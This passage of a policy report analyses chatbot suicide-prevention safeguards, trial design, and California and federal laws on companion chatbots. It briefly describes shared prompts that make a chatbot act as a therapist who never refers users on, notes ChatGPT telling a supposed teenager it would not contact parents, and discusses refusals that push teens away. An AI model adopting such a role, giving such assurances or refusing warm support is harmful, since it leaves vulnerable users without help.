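| Suicide attempt | A 25% fall from 3.8% over 18 months | 6,500 |
| Death by suicide | From 200 to 160 per 100,000 a year | 176,000 |

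The trials used different assumptions, such as an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the effect, so only large differences between the rows are informative. A trial that measures repeated suicidal behaviour needs few participants because the behaviour is common among patients who have recently attempted suicide. A chatbot trial could recruit such patients through hospitals, but its results might not apply to a teenager who has never made an attempt.

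An outcome that is easier to measure is useful only if changes in it predict changes in serious harm. Someone may score lower for suicidal thoughts because they feel better, or because they have learned that an honest answer leads to a phone call. A safeguard could increase helpline calls, which is a good sign if the calls help, and still drive other people to a worse chatbot. Researchers would do best to measure several outcomes, including sleep, contact with other people and non-fatal self-harm, in everyone they randomised.

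Scores from simulated conversations measure harm less directly. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025), in *Mindbench.ai*, cite at least 60 frameworks for evaluating or regulating AI but still find a "striking lack of empirical evidence" to help patients and clinicians judge particular models. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, test how models respond to simulated users at risk of suicide. They score only the text of the replies and deliberately ignore pop-ups, timers and referrals to human staff, so the test cannot evaluate most system-layer safeguards. The simulated users can end a conversation when they expect nothing more useful from it, and many did so in apparent frustration, but a simulation cannot show where a real person would go next.

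### Is it ethical to withhold a safeguard?

If a company believes that a parental alert could save a teenager's life, giving it to only half of the teenagers seems wrong. This objection is strongest when there is already good evidence that the safeguard works and the company could give it to everyone at once, but many chatbot safeguards lack such evidence.

The US outpatient trial shows that a well-meant programme can do harm. Patients offered one of its programmes, which taught simple skills for coping with distress, were 29% more likely to harm themselves than those who received only usual care, with an interval from 2% to 64%. Without a comparison group, the health systems might have adopted it for everyone. Gregory Simon and colleagues, who ran the trial, said the findings were not a reason to oppose efforts to identify and address suicide risk in health care, according to Psychiatric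 News (2022). They concluded only that these low-intensity versions had no benefit.

A trial can still offer help to everyone. On Koko, everyone the system flagged saw the list of crisis services, and only the extra step varied. A chatbot company could keep its helpline banner for everyone and test whether adding an alert improves outcomes. If it can introduce alerts only gradually, for instance because it has too few trained reviewers, choosing the order at random is no less fair than starting with the most convenient region. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse.

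Consent is harder, because telling users that researchers are studying how they evade alerts may change how they behave. The US outpatient trial randomised patients before asking for consent and invited only those assigned to a new programme, so the comparison group received normal care undisturbed. Koko relied on its terms of service for consent, and Jaroszewski and colleagues leave open how much users should know about such experiments. Asking a parent for permission to include a teenager could reveal conversations that the teenager wants to keep private.

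Anonymity makes ethics approval easier but limits what researchers can learn. In *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, Koko offered short mental health exercises to Tumblr users who had searched for certain terms. After consulting a university ethics board, the researchers concluded that an evaluation using only anonymous data did not count as human subjects research. But researchers can't match anonymous data to hospital records or find out whether the same person later opened another chatbot.

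### What companies would have to share

Researchers would mainly need records of which accounts had the safeguard and what happened to those accounts afterwards. They would not need to read most conversations.

| Data | What it would help measure |
|---|---|
| When each account got the safeguard, and which accounts had to wait | The safeguard's effect, separate from wider trends |
| Which accounts the company considered at risk beforehand | Outcomes for the same people, even if they later write less openly |
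| Changes to the model or the detector during the study | Whether something else explains the result |
| Logins, time spent and account closures | How many people left or cut down |
| Suspected second accounts and corrected ages | The share who evade the safeguard |
| Coded email addresses or phone numbers, sent to an independent body | The share who move to another participating company |

An independent body could match the coded addresses across companies without giving any of them the full list. The matching would miss people who used a new address, moved to a small companion site or ran a model on their own computer. The body would need strict limits on access to the list and a date for deleting it, because appearing on it could reveal that someone had been suicidal.

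Companies have already cooperated with outsiders to some extent, as they did for Transluce's evaluation, but they did not have to reveal what happened to real users after a restriction.

A first estimate of diversion would need much less data. If 20% of at-risk users would use another chatbot anyway, and a restriction raised this to 30%, about 290 replies from each group would be enough to detect the difference, using the same formula as for deaths. A company could delay a restriction for a random half of its adult at-risk users and let outside researchers survey both halves after one month and after six.

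## Which protections still work when users can leave?

Companies and lawmakers are already choosing remedies for circumvention and substitution, but each remedy blocks only some of the ways users can avoid safeguards. For example, a teenager who is prevented from opening a second ChatGPT account could still use a companion site run from abroad.

### Safe behaviour trained into the model

If a developer trains its model to withhold details of suicide methods from everyone, the limit applies in the company's own app, through the API and in a study app whose operator has never considered suicide risk. Users can't get around it by opening a new account or giving a false birthdate.

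In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviews Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit. She argues that chatbots must always refuse to give this information. She also describes people sharing instructions online that make a chatbot act as a therapist who never refers them to anyone else. Users can take these instructions from one product to another, so a monitor in a single app offers little protection against them. Whiteside wants chatbots to decline the role and help the person think of someone to talk to. A developer could train a model to do this.

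Some good behaviour comes from the product's instructions instead. Claude Fable 5.1 scored much lower when tested without them. If Anthropic could train the model to do as well without the instructions, people using wrapper apps would benefit too.

Safety training cannot alert a user's friend, and a strict limit also affects clinicians who have a good reason to ask. Anyone with enough skill can remove the safe behaviour from an open-weight model by training it further. Most people who download a model probably never do that, so safety training before release still protects them. But it does not protect people who switch to another developer's model, which is one reason to put duties on every company that offers a chatbot.

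### California's two laws

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state, however small the company. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These duties cover users of any age, so a teenager who poses as an adult should still get the referral.

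The law also applies to wrapper apps. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads "operator" as including any business that deploys a covered chatbot, even if another company built it. A talking teddy bear would probably be covered, because the exemption for voice assistants doesn't apply to devices likely to provoke an emotional response.

*SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also treats general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini as possible companions. But a study app that a student confides in might fall outside the law.

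In September 2026, California added a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Under the second option, a teenager can't avoid those protections by entering a false birthdate.

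Those protections include limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change. An operator that treats everyone as a child must keep the limits for a user until it actually knows they are an adult. Some adults would presumably leave before proving their age.

The daily limit applies separately to each operator's chatbots. A 14-year-old with accounts at three companies could spend six hours a day on companion chatbots without exceeding any company's limit.

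Adam's Law may also encourage companies to turn minors away. An operator that admits them has to assess risks to children, run a crisis protocol for them, build parental controls and take reasonable measures against a long list of harmful replies, while one that bars them mainly has to check ages and publish how it does so. If many companies bar minors because it is cheaper, more teenagers will face the kind of ban that Character.AI imposed, and some will look for a service that ignores the law.

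According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. But most of the new law's duties don't start until 1 July, so neither set of protections seems to apply in the first half of 2027.

### The federal GUARD Act

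The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 in the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 in April 2026, after narrowing the age checks to companion chatbots (Newsmax, *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids*, 2026). The committee sent the revised bill to the full Senate in May.

That version, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), covers anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to consumers, so it would reach wrapper apps. It would also require every companion user to have an account, so people could no longer use a companion without logging in. A typed birthdate would no longer be enough, and companies would have to periodically recheck verified users.

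Under its definition, a chatbot can qualify as a companion if it simulates emotional interaction and engages with a user's emotional disclosures, even without a name or a character. A court might decide that this describes ChatGPT in a conversation about loneliness. OpenAI could then have to exclude teenagers from such conversations or train ChatGPT to respond more coldly, and either change could send teenagers elsewhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that important definitions remain unclear, according to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots*.

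| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | GUARD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | State law | State law; most duties start in July 2027 | Sent to the full Senate in May 2026 |
| Whom it mainly protects | Users of any age | Under-18s | Under-18s |
| Wrapper apps | Included if they offer a companion | Included if they offer a companion | Included if they offer a companion |
| Foreign apps | Included if available in California | Included if available in California | Included if available to US consumers |
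| Model run alone at home | Probably no operator to regulate | Probably no operator to regulate | Probably no operator to regulate |

The last row is an inference from the definitions. A website that hosts an open-weight model has an operator, but a person who runs the model alone does not. A developer who publishes a model without a chat interface probably isn't offering a companion chatbot.

Congress could also take a different approach. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed a package of child-safety bills in June. A Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals, some of which deal with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators consider the House package "toothless".

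### Small developers and foreign apps

A law can apply to a foreign company without having much effect on it. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to every service accessible in the country, as Lueks and colleagues note, but regulators still have to find the people responsible and make them pay any fines. When US states required age checks for pornography, Pornhub's main rival ignored the laws, and searches for it increased.

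Under Adam's Law, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation. A companion site with 400 child users could face a penalty of up to $2 million, enough to close many small businesses, but an anonymous developer on another continent may never pay it. Regulators could ask app stores to remove the developer's app, as retailers removed the AI toys that failed safety tests. That would not affect a companion that runs on a website.

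Strict duties can also burden honest small developers. American Innovators Network argued that an earlier draft of Adam's Law would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law lets a company use one risk assessment for several similar chatbots. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue also don't have to publish a summary of their safety audit or send one to the state's attorney general.

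This exemption saves small companies work, but it hides the safety records of sites that users might move to after a restriction. California could instead base exemptions on the cost of each duty. Showing a helpline costs a small developer very little, while paying people to review conversations day and night may cost more than the app earns.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) similarly objects that the nearly 100 state chatbot bills already introduced could subject companies to conflicting rules that do little for children. Ambrose favors transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms over age verification and bans. But parental controls also fail when a teenager uses an account the parent doesn't know about, so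 this approach leaves open the most common way around safeguards.

### Age signals from devices and app stores

An age check tied to the phone, unlike one tied to a chatbot account, does not start again when the user opens a new account. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires an app's developer to request the user's age bracket from the operating system or app store when the user downloads and launches the app. Adam's Law relies on this signal, and *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes it as protecting privacy.

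If a 15-year-old's phone is registered with her real age, ChatGPT can still receive an age bracket showing that she is a minor when she opens a second account on that phone. A companion app can receive it too if she moves to one. Few other safeguards still work when a user switches companies, and this one doesn't require the company to collect her passport or a scan of her face.

The signal is wrong when she borrows her mother's tablet or inherits a phone still registered to an adult. It may also be missing when she uses a chatbot through a website, because the law requires developers to request it when someone downloads and launches an app. A developer who ignores the law can skip the request, and a person running a model at home has no reason to make one.

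Under the GUARD Act, age information from a device or app store would count only if it came from a verified form of identification. The Act would also forbid companies from treating someone as an adult just because they share a device or internet address with one. This second rule helps when a child has a separate profile on the family computer. If the child uses a parent's profile, they still appear to the company to be an adult, although age prediction might detect that they write like a 13-year-old.

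Operating systems could enforce parental controls as well as report a user's age. A reform in Germany requires operating system and app store companies to build in such controls, according to Lueks and colleagues. A control at this level could count the hours a child spends on all companion apps together, which would fix the weakness in California's daily limit. It could also block an app the parent has never heard of, if the app store labels it as a companion.

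More reliable age checks raise stronger privacy objections. US Senator Alex Padilla voted for the GUARD Act in committee but said he had concerns about the security of the data companies would collect, Newsmax reported. The Software and Information Industry Association opposed the bill partly because of the risks of collecting identity documents on a large scale. The bill would also prevent adults from using a companion without an account. German law, by contrast, requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where this is feasible and reasonable.

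Anonymity may matter especially to people in crisis. An adult who fears that an employer or former partner might learn of their suicidal thoughts may prefer an unregulated chatbot to one that requires a driving licence. Using an age bracket supplied by the phone is less likely to deter this person, though it will miss more teenagers.

### Conditions for developers

A model provider can set conditions for all the wrapper apps that use its API, including those in countries without a chatbot law. So far, these conditions have been loose, and most providers ask developers few questions at signup.

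A provider could require the developer of any product that offers companionship or serves children to declare who will use it, supply an identifier for each user, and have a working crisis protocol. The provider could then run its own test conversations on the app before and after launch. These would need to be long, because some AI toys failed only late in a conversation. The developer could also pass on the age bracket from the user's phone, so the model could treat a user as a teenager without the provider learning who they were.

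SB 243 gives developers a reason to cooperate. Bass, Berry & Sims expects the law's reporting duty to lead operators to talk with their chatbot suppliers and possibly amend their contracts, because operators will need accurate records of crisis referrals. A small developer could meet the duty more easily if the provider supplied the detector and the count of referrals.

The main weakness of providers' safety requirements is that developers can change providers or switch to an open-weight model, which has no supplier who can cut off access. If one provider requires a crisis protocol and its rivals don't, that provider may lose customers without making those customers' users any safer. A legal duty on operators helps because it still applies when an app changes its model.

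### Giving people less reason to leave or hide

All of these measures try to close a way out. A company can also make its users less likely to look for one.

#### Staying in the conversation

Whiteside thinks chatbots should connect users with other people. When someone seems close to acting on suicidal thoughts, she wants the chatbot to help them through the next ten minutes and keep suggesting ways to calm down while offering to connect them to 988, the US crisis line. She also wants chatbot companies to help pay for crisis services so that someone is available to answer. Her proposals draw on suicide prevention research and her own experience of suicidal thoughts, but nobody has tested this combination on people who might otherwise switch.

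Adam's Law could make companies more cautious than it requires. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or trying to treat the child's mental health, and families can sue if a violation causes harm. A warm reply to a frightened 14-year-old breaks neither rule, but a company's lawyers may feel safer with a short refusal and a phone number, which would give the child a reason to try elsewhere. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing examples of supportive replies they consider acceptable.

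#### Warning users before a restriction

On the day the GUARD Act took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Minors would all lose their companions at the same time, and so would adults who had not yet completed the check. Some evidence links abrupt cut-offs to greater distress.

Lawmakers could require a month's notice, gradually shorter sessions and information about other sources of support. They could also let users keep a copy of their conversations, as China's rules do, although a saved history makes it easier to rebuild the companion on a less safe service. A notice period also keeps a harmful chatbot available for longer, so a company could end sexual or dangerous conversations immediately and phase out the rest.

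The default settings in Adam's Law may prevent some of this attachment from forming. They turn off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations for children, with looser rules from age 16. Children may find a companion that remembers little easier to give up, but also easier to replace with another. The law makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, so OpenAI could probably keep using its safety summaries.

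#### Clear rules about who finds out

People have less reason to hide things if they know what will happen to what they disclose. Under Adam's Law, a company must tell children with linked accounts that a parent may receive a notice, and tell them again when it sends one. ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents while notifications were on, which would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

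The threshold for a notice is high. A June draft of the law would have required one within 12 hours whenever an account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final version requires one only when the company finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. This narrower rule lets teenagers discuss a bad week without alarming their parents, but it can miss danger that builds slowly. OpenAI relaxed a similar standard for police referrals after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

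Even when the threat is imminent, the final text seems to let a company choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. The summary from Senator Steve Padilla's office mentions parental notice but not this alternative. The company must not send a notice that could put the child in serious danger, which matters for a teenager with a violent father. If a company learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

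#### Contacts the user has chosen

Whiteside's coalition of clinicians, researchers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts asks companies to avoid "carceral" responses, meaning those that rely on police or confinement. Contacting a friend the user has chosen is a gentler alternative. OpenAI offers this only to adults, and Adam's Law provides only for parents, guardians and crisis services. A teenager who cannot safely talk to anyone at home might accept an aunt or a school counsellor as a contact, though a company would need a way to check that the chosen adult was suitable.

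If a company alerts a friend the user has chosen as a contact before the user leaves, that friend can keep calling after the user has deleted the app, whichever chatbot the user turns to next. But having a chosen contact does not stop anyone from changing chatbots, and the company can no longer send an alert once the user has gone.
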